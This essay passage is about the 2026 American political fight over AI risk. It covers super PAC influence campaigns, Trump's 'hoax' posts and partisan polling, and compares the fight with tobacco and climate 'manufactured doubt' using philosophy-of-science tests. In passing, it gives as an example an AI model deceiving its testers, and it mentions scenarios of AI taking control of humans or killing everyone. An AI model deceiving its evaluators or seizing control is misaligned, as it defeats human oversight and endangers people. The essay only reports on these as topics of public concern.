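People can argue for a single national AI rulebook without denying that AI is dangerous, because the dispute is about the remedy. Most of Leading the Future's known policy goals are of this kind. A super PAC can also defeat a candidate without discussing its donors' industry. The publication Obsolete, whose author is a critic of the Leading the Future network, describes a cryptocurrency super PAC that attacked candidates on whatever subject was most useful and never mentioned cryptocurrency. Chris Lehane, now OpenAI's chief lobbyist, organized that super PAC and later helped set up Leading the Future, though he says he is not involved in its daily decisions.

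Leading the Future's sister nonprofit, Build American AI, tried to influence public opinion more directly. In May 2026, the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies had offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread the group's message that Chinese AI threatens Americans. Lorenz knew about the campaign because someone had tried to recruit her. The message gives people a reason to oppose slowing down American companies without denying that AI could be dangerous. If anything, it implies that powerful AI would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

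Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that Build American AI was paying a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" to attack critics of the industry. Leading the Future replied that an outside vendor had used the platform without its knowledge, and that it had ended the relationship.

Lorenz and Johnston later connected Build American AI to two accounts on X. One, "Doomers are dumb," mocked people who fear AI, and the other, "John Doomer," posed as one of them. The second account replied to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle, and claimed that an AI apocalypse was less than 12 months away. If the group was behind both accounts, this comes much closer to manufactured doubt than the China campaign does. A reader who took "John Doomer" for a typical critic of AI would have a reason to dismiss other critics too, without learning anything about whether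 they were right.

OpenAI says it has no corporate affiliation with either group and has given them no money or other support. According to Obsolete, Build American AI's director called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a reporter, but OpenAI denied being one. Brockman's donations are public, but he made them personally. There are no internal documents like the tobacco companies' to draw on, so the evidence for who directed these accounts comes from two investigators and may change.

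### The president and the "hoax"

On September 14, two days after Amodei called for slower development, Trump wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX." According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he suggested that the people calling for guardrails had also warned about climate change, which he called a hoax too. He wrote that the only control AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT."

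In these posts, Trump went further than Leading the Future's stated aims by denying the risk itself, and he gave his supporters a political reason to agree with him. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that Trump put the fear of AI in the same category as his impeachments and the Russia investigation, and accused Democrats of stirring up the panic. A supporter who already rejected the impeachments and the investigation could reject AI risk too, without looking into how AI works.

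Some of Trump's allies had already called the alarm manufactured. His AI adviser, David Sacks, had described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts also suggested that the September warnings were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election. A warning could still be correct even if someone paid for it.

House Speaker Mike Johnson offered a much narrower interpretation the next day, saying that Trump meant "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years," as quoted in Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. Many of those giving the warnings could agree with that prediction. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance of human extinction within a decade still thinks it probably won't happen. Johnson's version leaves out the actual disagreement, which is over whether a 10 percent chance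 would justify new rules.

On September 29, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed what the White House called an "Accord on Super Intelligence." The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls and an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. In early October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force."

The accord suits a president who thinks the danger is exaggerated and the companies can manage it, or who wants to head off a law. One who saw no danger at all would have little reason to want auditors. Within two weeks, Trump had therefore moved from denying a risk to arguing, in effect, about the remedy, while still opposing binding rules. Interested parties in the earlier disputes often moved in this direction too, though usually over years.

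### Leaders who didn't follow their party

On September 15, Senator Bernie Sanders, a leading figure on the American left, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, headlined an event called "The Pro-Human Assembly." Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that speakers there demanded a much stronger response to AI. Sanders had also proposed banning the development of superintelligence. A Republican who shares these concerns can therefore point to Bannon as well as Sanders, which may make it easier to disagree with the president without seeming to change sides.

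Some elected Republicans have broken with the president too. Donalds supports state rules, and Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, whom Public First backed, introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear-related risks. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, co-leads Public First.

Democrats don't all agree either. Jimmy Panetta, a California congressman who received nearly $600,000 in support from Leading the Future's Democratic arm, said he had concerns about AI but stressed "preserving American innovation and competitiveness." Jon Ossoff of Georgia mentioned human extinction in his victory speech and accused technology executives of building bunkers while warning about their own products.

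Republican politicians who accepted climate science became rare and sometimes lost primaries. Party leaders have taken partly opposite sides on AI, and the president has a clear position, but neither party has required its members to agree with its leaders on the issue.

### When the gap among voters opened

The clearest sign of a political divide over extinction comes from YouGov, a polling company. On April 3, 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth." Forty-six percent were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares liberals and conservatives:

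| Concerned about AI ending humanity | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

Conservatives were slightly more concerned about AI than liberals in 2023, but by 2026 liberals were more concerned by 17 points. Rising concern among liberals accounts for 19 points of this 20-point shift, so a campaign that made conservatives less worried can't explain it. The change was also more one-sided than on climate change, where belief fell among Republicans and rose among Democrats.

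YouGov had published the comparison by September 15, the day after Trump's posts. But YouGov can complete a poll in a day, as it did in April 2023, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that the gap existed before the posts. Earlier polls provide better evidence.

In December 2025, 63 percent of voters told Fox News they were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points from two years earlier. Among liberals the increase was 13 points, according to the network's *Voters say go slow on AI development*. When YouGov asked about technology in general between February 18 and March 1, 2026, 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans were concerned that some technology would end the human race. This modest partisan gap existed more than six months before the president called the danger a hoax.

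But the wording of the question mattered a great deal. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports that 52 percent of voters polled between February 28 and March 2 were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. Republicans (58 percent) and MAGA supporters (61 percent) were among the most concerned groups. So in nearly the same week, Republicans looked less worried than Democrats about technology ending humanity, but more worried than the average voter about AI taking control. Perhaps "control" reminds conservatives of things they already dislike, such as surveillance or powerful institutions.

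Other surveys from before the posts found little or no partisan divide. Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. Its model, which included several personal characteristics, explained only 8 percent of the variation in concern. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) also concluded that AI is "not a polarized issue," although the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

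Not every kind of worry about AI increased. The Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked Americans how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in the summer of 2023, and was still 52 percent in June 2026. People can feel much the same about AI in daily life while becoming more afraid of what a future system might do.

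### What changed after the posts

Politico's poll ran from September 13 to 15, so some people answered before Trump's posts and some after. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the results for 2,064 adults, grouped by their 2024 vote. The pollster, Public First, is a London research firm, not the super PAC network. On both the left and the right, 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Another 26 percent on the left and 17 percent on the right saw a significant risk, and 29 percent on the left and 27 percent on the right saw a moderate one.

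Adding these answers gives the widely reported figure that 63 percent of Americans think AI could destroy humanity. The total drops to 37 percent without the people who chose "moderate," which could mean almost any chance from 2 to 40 percent. People can cite the higher figure to show that the public is terrified or the lower one to play down the fear.

Two polls from the following week seem to disagree about whether concern over AI follows party lines. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans polled from September 16 to 18 worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and that views didn't closely follow age or party. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats and only 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in a poll from September 18 to 21. YouGov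 conducted both polls, so the disagreement can't come from a difference between polling companies. Asking whether people are worried at all may miss differences in how strongly they feel, which asking whether the risks are "very serious" picks up.

ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,545 adults between October 9 and 13. Thirty-three percent saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to ABC's report in The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The share was 40 percent among Democrats, 34 percent among independents and 24 percent among Republicans.

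The parties were further apart on economic inequality. Sixty-six percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would increase it, a gap of 30 points compared with 16 for extinction. Democrats and Republicans have long disagreed about inequality, so at least some of the gap over AI probably comes from such older disagreements, much as the parties' general split over environmental regulation helps explain their split over climate change.

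The best available test of the posts' effect is to compare answers to a question about regulation that two organizations asked in similar words. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers surveys taken before the posts, and ABC polled about a month after them.

| Dates in 2026 | Share wanting the government to do more to regulate AI: Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
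|---|---|---|---|
| February 17–March 20 (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| June 16–July 19 (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| October 9–13 (The Pulse of NH) | 80% | 54% | 26 |

Each of Annenberg's gaps has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the table shows no clear change. There may have been a small one, and the questions differed, since ABC asked only about the federal government. But if many Republicans had taken the president's posts as a signal to oppose regulation, Republican support should have fallen by more than the table shows. Most Republicans still wanted more regulation a month later.

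The remaining polls before the election also found concern in both parties, with some differences between them. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* describes an AP-NORC survey in which 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans. About 8 in 10 adults, including most people in both parties, called it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control.

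On Election Day, two-thirds of voters told NBC's exit poll that AI will harm society more than it will help, according to NDTV Profit. In ABC's October poll, 57 percent of adults said AI is bad for society. The difference doesn't necessarily mean opinion became more negative in three weeks, because NBC asked for a prediction and surveyed only people who had voted, in an election that favored Democrats.

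### How to interpret the gap

Some evidence supports the comparison with climate change. A partisan gap that barely existed in 2023 has opened, and a Republican president has told his voters to see the warnings as a partisan trick. The 16-point gap on extinction in ABC's poll is larger than the 11-point gap Gallup found in 2001 on whether global warming had begun. But the two figures come from very different questions. Conservatives also have not become noticeably less worried about AI since 2023, and a majority of Republicans still want more regulation.

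Liberals may instead be reacting to Trump. He had close ties to technology executives before he mentioned a hoax, and in October 92 percent of Democrats disapproved of his handling of AI. Seeing him promote AI could make liberals more suspicious of it, much as Democrats' messages on climate science put off some Republicans. This would explain why nearly all of the shift came from the left. But liberals also had other reasons to worry, including much more capable systems and the summer's cyberattacks. The gap should shrink after Trump leaves office if he is the main cause, but it could persist if doubt about AI risk has become a sign of group membership.

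On the whole, the 2026 polls showed broad concern about AI and a modest gap between the parties. About half of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI, while 26 percent preferred the Democrats and 19 percent the Republicans. Republicans were divided over how the president was handling AI. Eighty percent of those who identified with MAGA approved, compared with 49 percent of other Republicans.

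Opinion on data centers shows that many Republicans don't simply follow Trump on AI. He strongly supports building data centers, but between the winter and summer Annenberg surveys, opposition to new ones in people's own areas rose from 39 to 54 percent among Republicans, a slightly larger increase than among Democrats. Voters can judge a data center without a politician's help because it affects their electricity bills and the view from their homes. They can't observe superintelligence at all, which could make them more dependent on leaders they trust.

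Many people also haven't settled on a view. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both surveys, about four months apart, and the correlation between their first and second answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64. A correlation of 1 would mean that people had kept the same order from most to least optimistic. Some of the difference arises because people answer survey questions a little differently each time, but leaders or events could still change minds. Interviewing the same people again would show whether Republicans who wanted more regulation in July had changed their minds after September. An experiment could go further by showing the president's posts to a random half of a group of Republicans and comparing the two halves' answers.

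## Telling honest claims from interested ones, for doubt and for alarm

President Trump called the warnings about AI a hoax, while some people who want strict rules for AI say the companies exaggerate the danger for their own benefit. Both accusations are about motive, which outsiders can rarely observe. Philosophers of science have looked for ways to recognize harmful dissent without knowing the dissenters' motives, and most of the questions they ask apply to warnings too.

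### Four conditions for harmful dissent

According to Biddle and Leuschner's *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt* (2015), the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, offered $10,000 to scientists whose results contradicted a major IPCC report. They find it surprisingly hard to explain why the offer seems wrong. Scientists often hope for a particular result, and a desire for money or fame can help science by leading researchers to try different approaches. Someone who cared about money and not at all about the truth would be a problem, but that is hard to prove about anyone, and some contrarians are sincere.

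Biddle and Leuschner therefore look at the research and at who would suffer if it were wrong. In their account, dissent from a hypothesis harms science if all four of these conditions hold:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research breaks established standards.
3. The research protects producers from costly mistakes by exposing the public to a greater risk of mistakes.
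4. The two kinds of mistake fall largely on different people.

For example, some industry-funded laboratories tested bisphenol A on a strain of rat that responds poorly to estrogen. An expert group convened by the US National Toxicology Program had said that researchers should choose animals for their responsiveness, not for convenience. Using this rat broke that standard. It also made the tests less likely to raise a false alarm, which helped manufacturers, and more likely to miss a real harm.

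Biddle and Leuschner worry mainly about harm to research itself. In 1998, Michael Mann and two colleagues published the "hockey stick," a graph of past temperatures that rises sharply in the twentieth century. Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, neither of them a climate scientist, attacked its statistics. In 2005, a congressman cited the dispute when he demanded Mann's computer code and funding sources, among other things. Answering such demands takes time away from research, and other scientists may avoid subjects that attract them. By contrast, a bad argument against Einstein's account of simultaneity does almost no harm to physicists' work, because no industry would gain from spreading it.

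The hockey stick also shows how hard the second condition is to apply. A National Academy of Sciences panel largely supported Mann's conclusions, with high confidence for the past 400 years and less for earlier centuries. But it agreed with his critics, McIntyre and McKitrick, that one of his statistical methods tended to produce a hockey-stick shape, although this made little difference to the result. They had found a real flaw but drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

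### The case against such tests

*The Fight Against Doubt*, by the philosophers de Melo-Martín and Intemann, argues that the usual criteria for identifying bad dissent are flawed and that the usual remedies could make matters worse. A rule that excluded everyone with a financial stake would have excluded Paul Offit, a prominent defender of vaccines who had investments in the vaccine industry, and Rajendra Pachauri, a former chair of the IPCC who had investments in alternative energy. Both examples come from the book and are given in a review by the philosopher Katherine Furman, also titled *The Fight against Doubt*.

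Intemann and de Melo-Martín (2014), in *Are there limits to scientists' obligations to seek and engage dissenters?*, also reject two less crude criteria: that dissenters must respond to criticism, and that they must share some standards with their opponents. The history of lead supports rejecting the second. Clair Patterson was attacking one of toxicology's own standards, since his main complaint was that toxicologists were comparing people with the wrong baseline. Interested parties can also help write the standards, as Philip Morris tried to do with its rules for "good epidemiology."

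Biddle and Leuschner can answer the Patterson example, because his dissent protected the public rather than the lead companies and so fails their third condition. But this answer also shows that their account can be used to identify harmful doubt about a risk, but not a harmful false alarm.

*Who's Afraid of Dissent?*, by the same two critics, calls it "both misguided and dangerous" to target dissent as an obstacle to policy. They think the public can tolerate a lot of bad dissent as long as people trust scientists. Furman recounts their example of Thabo Mbeki, South Africa's president from 1999 to 2008, who suspected AIDS researchers of racism and turned to scientists outside the mainstream. About 330,000 South Africans died avoidably as a result. It seems right that the dissenters would have had little influence without his mistrust, but tobacco companies also worked to create mistrust,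 so trust can't be the whole remedy.

Like Sarewitz, the critics warn that arguing about bad science can hide a conflict of values. American regulators found the emergency contraceptive Plan B safe for females of all ages, but the government kept restrictions on selling it to girls under 17 until a court intervened. Another safety trial will not change the mind of someone who objects on moral grounds to selling it to a 14-year-old. De Melo-Martín and Intemann want scientists to be more open about their own value judgments. Furman doubts that this would help most people, because it takes expertise to notice such judgments. Few people who read that prices rose 3 percent know that a statistician had to decide how heavily to weight each household's spending.

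These objections are stronger against using the tests to decide who may speak than against publicizing how someone produced a piece of research. When the emails about the glyphosate review became public, people could still argue that glyphosate is safe, and readers learned something they needed to know about the review.

### What a motive can and can't show

A bad motive affects how much people should trust a speaker's word, but it doesn't make the claim false. If a company would call its product safe whether or not it was, people learn almost nothing from its assurance, though the assurance isn't evidence of harm either.

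This discount applies only to what people have to take on trust. If the company publishes its full data, other scientists can check the analysis, and the funding no longer matters for the parts they have checked. A financial interest justifies closer scrutiny of what readers can't see, such as which results the company left out, why it chose a particular comparison and who wrote the paper.

### A tobacco-funded study of passive smoking

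Enstrom and Kabat (2003), in *Environmental tobacco smoke and tobacco related mortality in a prospective study*, used data on 118,094 Californians whom the American Cancer Society had enrolled in a study in 1959. They focused on the 35,561 who had never smoked and whose spouses were also in the study, and compared death rates through 1998 between those married to current or former smokers and those married to people who had never smoked.

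| Cause of death | Relative risk for women (95% interval) | Relative risk for men (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 1.01 (0.94–1.08) | 0.94 (0.85–1.05) |
| Lung cancer | 0.99 (0.72–1.37) | 0.75 (0.42–1.35) |

Earlier reviews had put the increase in risk at about 25 percent for both diseases. Enstrom and Kabat concluded that their results "do not support a causal relation," although they could not rule out a small effect.

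The Cancer Society had paid for the study until 1972. A University of California program financed by a cigarette tax then supported further follow-up, but declined to continue. The last part, including the analysis, relied on money from the Center for Indoor Air Research, through which tobacco companies funded work on secondhand smoke. Enstrom and Kabat disclosed this in the paper, adding that Enstrom had taken tobacco money because he could not get equivalent funds elsewhere and that Kabat had received none until the previous year. Researchers who searched the industry's archive later reported that the two had long-standing financial and working relationships with the industry, and argued that disclosure alone may not fully inform readers.

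*Tobacco industry publishes disinformation* (Thun, 2003), a letter on behalf of the Cancer Society, called the study "fatally flawed because of misclassification of exposure." The society had designed the study to measure the effects of active smoking. In 1959 people breathed smoke at work, in restaurants and on buses, so a woman with a nonsmoking husband could count as unexposed even if she sat all day beside colleagues who smoked.

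Enstrom's reply, *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research* (2007), cites a 1999 survey of surviving participants. Among those who had been married to nonsmokers, 62 percent of women and 44 percent of men reported no regular exposure to other people's smoke. This shows that the groups differed, but it also implies that more than a third of the "unexposed" women and more than half of the "unexposed" men had regularly breathed smoke.

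Suppose exposure raises the risk of heart disease by 30 percent, and all the women married to smokers were exposed, along with 38 percent of those married to nonsmokers. The measured increase would be about 17 percent. If only 70 percent of the smokers' wives were exposed, because some husbands quit or died, it would be about 9 percent, just outside the interval in the table. So misclassification could hide much of a real effect, though it would have to be severe to hide all of it among women. Enstrom and Kabat conceded that it could largely hide an effect among men. They also found no increase in heart disease deaths between 1960 and 1965, when few of the spouses had had time to quit.

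The funding alone doesn't explain the result. According to Enstrom, the Cancer Society's own 1981 analysis of the nationwide study found "very little, if any" extra lung cancer among nonsmoking women married to smokers, and no tobacco company paid for that analysis. He also says that a 2005 review excluded his study because of misclassification but included others from the same period without mentioning the problem. If so, the reviewers applied a stricter standard to a result they disliked.

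The main problem with the lung cancer finding is its imprecision. The interval for women, 0.72 to 1.37, easily includes the accepted increase of about 23 percent. If we combine the new result for women with an earlier pooled estimate, weighting each by its precision, the increase falls only from 23 to about 21 percent. For heart disease, the same calculation lowers it from 25 to about 14 percent, so the argument over misclassification matters much more there. A journalist who reported that the study had found passive smoking harmless would have been wrong about both diseases.

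The study meets all of Biddle and Leuschner's conditions except possibly one. Wrongly denying that passive smoking kills would have severe consequences, and nonsmokers would suffer them while tobacco companies gained. Misclassification also tends to make a harmful exposure look safer, which favors producers. The disputed condition is whether the study broke accepted standards. It went through ordinary peer review and used the same comparison of spouses as most of its predecessors, which suggests that it did not, though Thun would presumably disagree. The case therefore depends on the condition that takes the most expertise to judge, much as de Melo-Martín and Intemann would expect.

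Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*, asked in *Agreeing the limits of conflicts of interest* (2003) how much conflict of interest an editor can allow before a study's findings become unsafe. He thought medicine had been too imprecise about this for critics to single out one paper. Richard Smith, who edited the *British Medical Journal* when it published the paper, later wrote that it would be "antiscience to suppress systematically one source of research."

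Some of the criticism went beyond the evidence. Enstrom says that opponents held a press conference to debunk the paper before they could have read the full version. But he also goes too far when he compares them to Trofim Lysenko, whose rivals in Soviet biology lost their jobs and in some cases their lives. A leading journal published Enstrom's paper, and its editor defended it.

People who believe a risk is real can also exaggerate it. In *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects*, Siegel criticizes antismoking groups for misleading claims about the short-term effects of secondhand smoke on the heart. He had testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities, but he says other advocates accused him of taking tobacco money and expelled him from an email list. In Quillette's *Dogmatism, Data, and Public Health* (2023), Kabat calls the campaign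 against smoking an unqualified success for public health but says a moral crusade overshadowed the science. One can accept that complaint and still think secondhand smoke causes disease.

### When the industry was right about saccharin

In a Canadian government study, male rats fed a diet of 5 percent saccharin developed bladder tumors. The US Food and Drug Administration proposed a ban in 1977, because a 1958 law prohibited any food additive that caused cancer in animals, regardless of dose. The Calorie Control Council, a trade group for makers of diet foods, responded with advertisements saying that a person would have to drink hundreds of diet sodas a day to match the rats' dose. Congress blocked the ban and required warnings on saccharin instead.

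The argument about sodas was weaker than it sounded. Toxicologists give animals large doses because they can afford to test only a few. If an ordinary dose caused cancer in 1 in 1,000 rats, a group of 50 would show no cases about 95 percent of the time. But at the same rate, there would be 200,000 cases among 200 million people.

Better evidence came later. A 1980 study compared about 3,000 Americans who had bladder cancer with nearly 5,800 who didn't, and found no overall increase in risk among people who used artificial sweeteners. Laboratory researchers also traced the rats' tumors to an irritating solid that huge doses of saccharin form in rats' urine but not in people's. The industry had been largely right, though not for the reason in its advertisements, so anyone persuaded by the soda argument would have been right by luck. Dismissing the industry's doubts because of who expressed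 them would still have led to the wrong conclusion.

Biddle and Leuschner's account works well for the saccharin case. The research that cleared saccharin met ordinary scientific standards. A mistaken ban would also have harmed people with diabetes, not just producers, by removing the only low-calorie sweetener then on the American market.

### The charge that AI companies manufacture alarm

Critics accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger of their own products. One possible motive is that the warnings advertise how powerful the products are. An article in Prospect argues that AI's promoters and the people who fear it both "proclaim the technology's awesome power." When an AI researcher predicts human extinction, journalists tend to assume that someone who builds the technology must know best. In the article, Emily Bender complains about how news media decide who counts as an expert,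 ignoring critics from outside the industry or treating them as mere skeptics.

This argument shows that companies may benefit from the warnings, but not that they issue them for that reason. *Prospect* even suggests that technology companies now seem to believe their own myth. If they do, they may be mistaken or vain, but they are not manufacturing alarm the way tobacco companies manufactured doubt.

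Another accusation is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as lost jobs and the use of writers' work without permission. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, writes in *Prospect* that if governments regulate a "future fantasy," they "lose sight of where the real power lies." Some evidence suggests that the public is not distracted in this way. In experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Legislators might behave differently, since they can pass only so many laws.

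The most common accusation, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, is regulatory capture. The AI researcher Andrew Ng said in 2023 that some large companies were stoking fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with freely available models. Earlier that year, Sam Altman had asked the Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable AI. Small companies would find such rules harder to afford. If complying costs $50 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.25 percent of its revenue, while one with $100 million would spend half.

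In a 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen borrowed an economist's account of why American towns banned Sunday sales of alcohol. Baptists sincerely wanted the ban, while bootleggers wanted it because it brought them customers. He thought calls to restrict AI had both kinds of supporter. The comparison is useful because it allows that some people who warn about AI may be sincere. But the fact that others would profit from restrictions doesn't show that the warnings are wrong, just as the bootleggers' profits didn't show that drinking was harmless.

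### How good are the replies?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, calls all these stories "clearly false." He isn't neutral, since he helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI may kill everyone.

His first reply is that experts without ties to the big companies are just as worried. He cites the concern reported in the AI Impacts survey, most of whose respondents were academics, and the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun. This is good evidence that the companies didn't invent the fear, but showing that outsiders are just as worried would take a comparison of the two groups. Hinton is also a poor example of an outsider, because he worked at Google for ten years before resigning in 2023.

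Some organizations that warn about AI are independent of the companies but depend on donors who own part of one. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on reducing risks from AI. Its main funder, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, invested in Anthropic. So did Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also supports AI safety groups. Even donors with no such stake can enlarge a field by funding people who already share their concerns, as drug companies did with researchers whose methods suited them. But most professors who answered the survey don't live on these grants, so philanthropy can explain the number of safety organizations better than it can explain why ordinary AI researchers are worried.

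Alexander's next reply is that several leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies to promote. Dario Amodei took part in a long debate about the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, when he didn't work in the technology industry. In February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and that governments should regulate it. Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014. (Musk was not a complete outsider by then, because he had invested in DeepMind, which Google bought that January.)

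These dates make it very unlikely that the men invented the fear to sell a product, but they could still be using it that way now. People can also keep a belief while changing what they want done about it. In 2023 Altman asked for licensing, but in May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI would be disastrous. He may have had good reasons, such as competition with China, but his company also had much more to lose by then.

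The same test works in favor of some doubters. If Amodei's early statements are evidence that he is sincere, LeCun's are evidence that he is too. Alexander mentions that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and isn't worried. LeCun was already dismissing fears of an AI takeover years before he founded that company, though he worked for Facebook at the time.

People have also given up money to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, though he thought refusing could cost him about $2 million in shares. OpenAI later said it would not take back such shares. According to Alexander, Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic. A person who expects to lose that much is probably sincere, but may still be wrong. Both men left because they thought their employers were acting recklessly, so their sincerity is evidence against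 the companies' claim to take the danger seriously.

Companies' positions on particular bills are another test. In 2024, California legislators passed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans for AI models costing more than $100 million to train. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic asked for changes and, after getting some, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

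OpenAI's opposition fits poorly with the theory of regulatory capture, because the bill would have spared most small companies while covering OpenAI's largest rivals. It also fits poorly with OpenAI's warnings, since the bill addressed the kind of catastrophe Altman had described, though someone can fear AI and still think a bill is badly written. Critics shouldn't treat support for a bill as proof of capture and opposition as proof of greed, because then no position could count against their theory.

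### What would separate sincere claims from self-serving ones

Biddle and Leuschner's second condition helps little with predictions of extinction, because researchers have no established standards for estimating that risk. It works better for narrower claims. If a company reports that its model deceived its testers, for example, outsiders can ask whether it published enough detail for others to repeat the test. For broader claims, the speakers' behavior is more useful evidence.

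| What to look at | Sign of a self-serving warning | Sign of a self-serving doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Internal records | Executives privately call the danger remote | Company scientists privately accept the danger |
| Position on rules | The company supports only rules that hurt rivals more | The company opposes every rule, including cheap ones |
| Response to evidence | Reassuring results never soften the warning | The company demands more proof each time someone supplies it |
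| Use of money | The company spends little on preventing the danger | The company avoids research that might find harm |
| Timing | Warnings grow before a sale of shares and then fade | Doubt ends when the company has a substitute to sell |

Internal records are the most informative evidence because they can contradict a company's public statements. If OpenAI's or Anthropic's files showed executives laughing at the idea of extinction, that would be strong evidence of manufactured alarm. Files showing they were more frightened than they admitted would instead suggest they were playing down the danger. Nobody outside the companies has seen enough of their records to know.

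Timing is much weaker evidence, because someone who sincerely fears AI will also speak up when a more capable model appears, which is often when its maker is raising money. The timing of DuPont's change of position on CFCs is similarly ambiguous.

A company's position on rules is easier to observe. A sincere company should accept some rule that costs it more than it costs its rivals, such as a limit on the most expensive training runs, and let outsiders check whether it complies. A sincere doubter should be willing to support precautions that would waste little if the danger turned out to be imaginary, such as reporting accidents. Gary Marcus passes this test because he supports regulation despite his doubts.

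Both sides could also say in advance what would change their minds. DuPont made such a promise about CFCs, but DuPont itself would decide which research was credible. An AI company could avoid that problem by naming a test result that would make it stop training a model and letting an outside group run the test. A skeptic could name a result that would lead him to support a limit. Other people could then check whether each side kept its word, though this would not reveal either side's motives.
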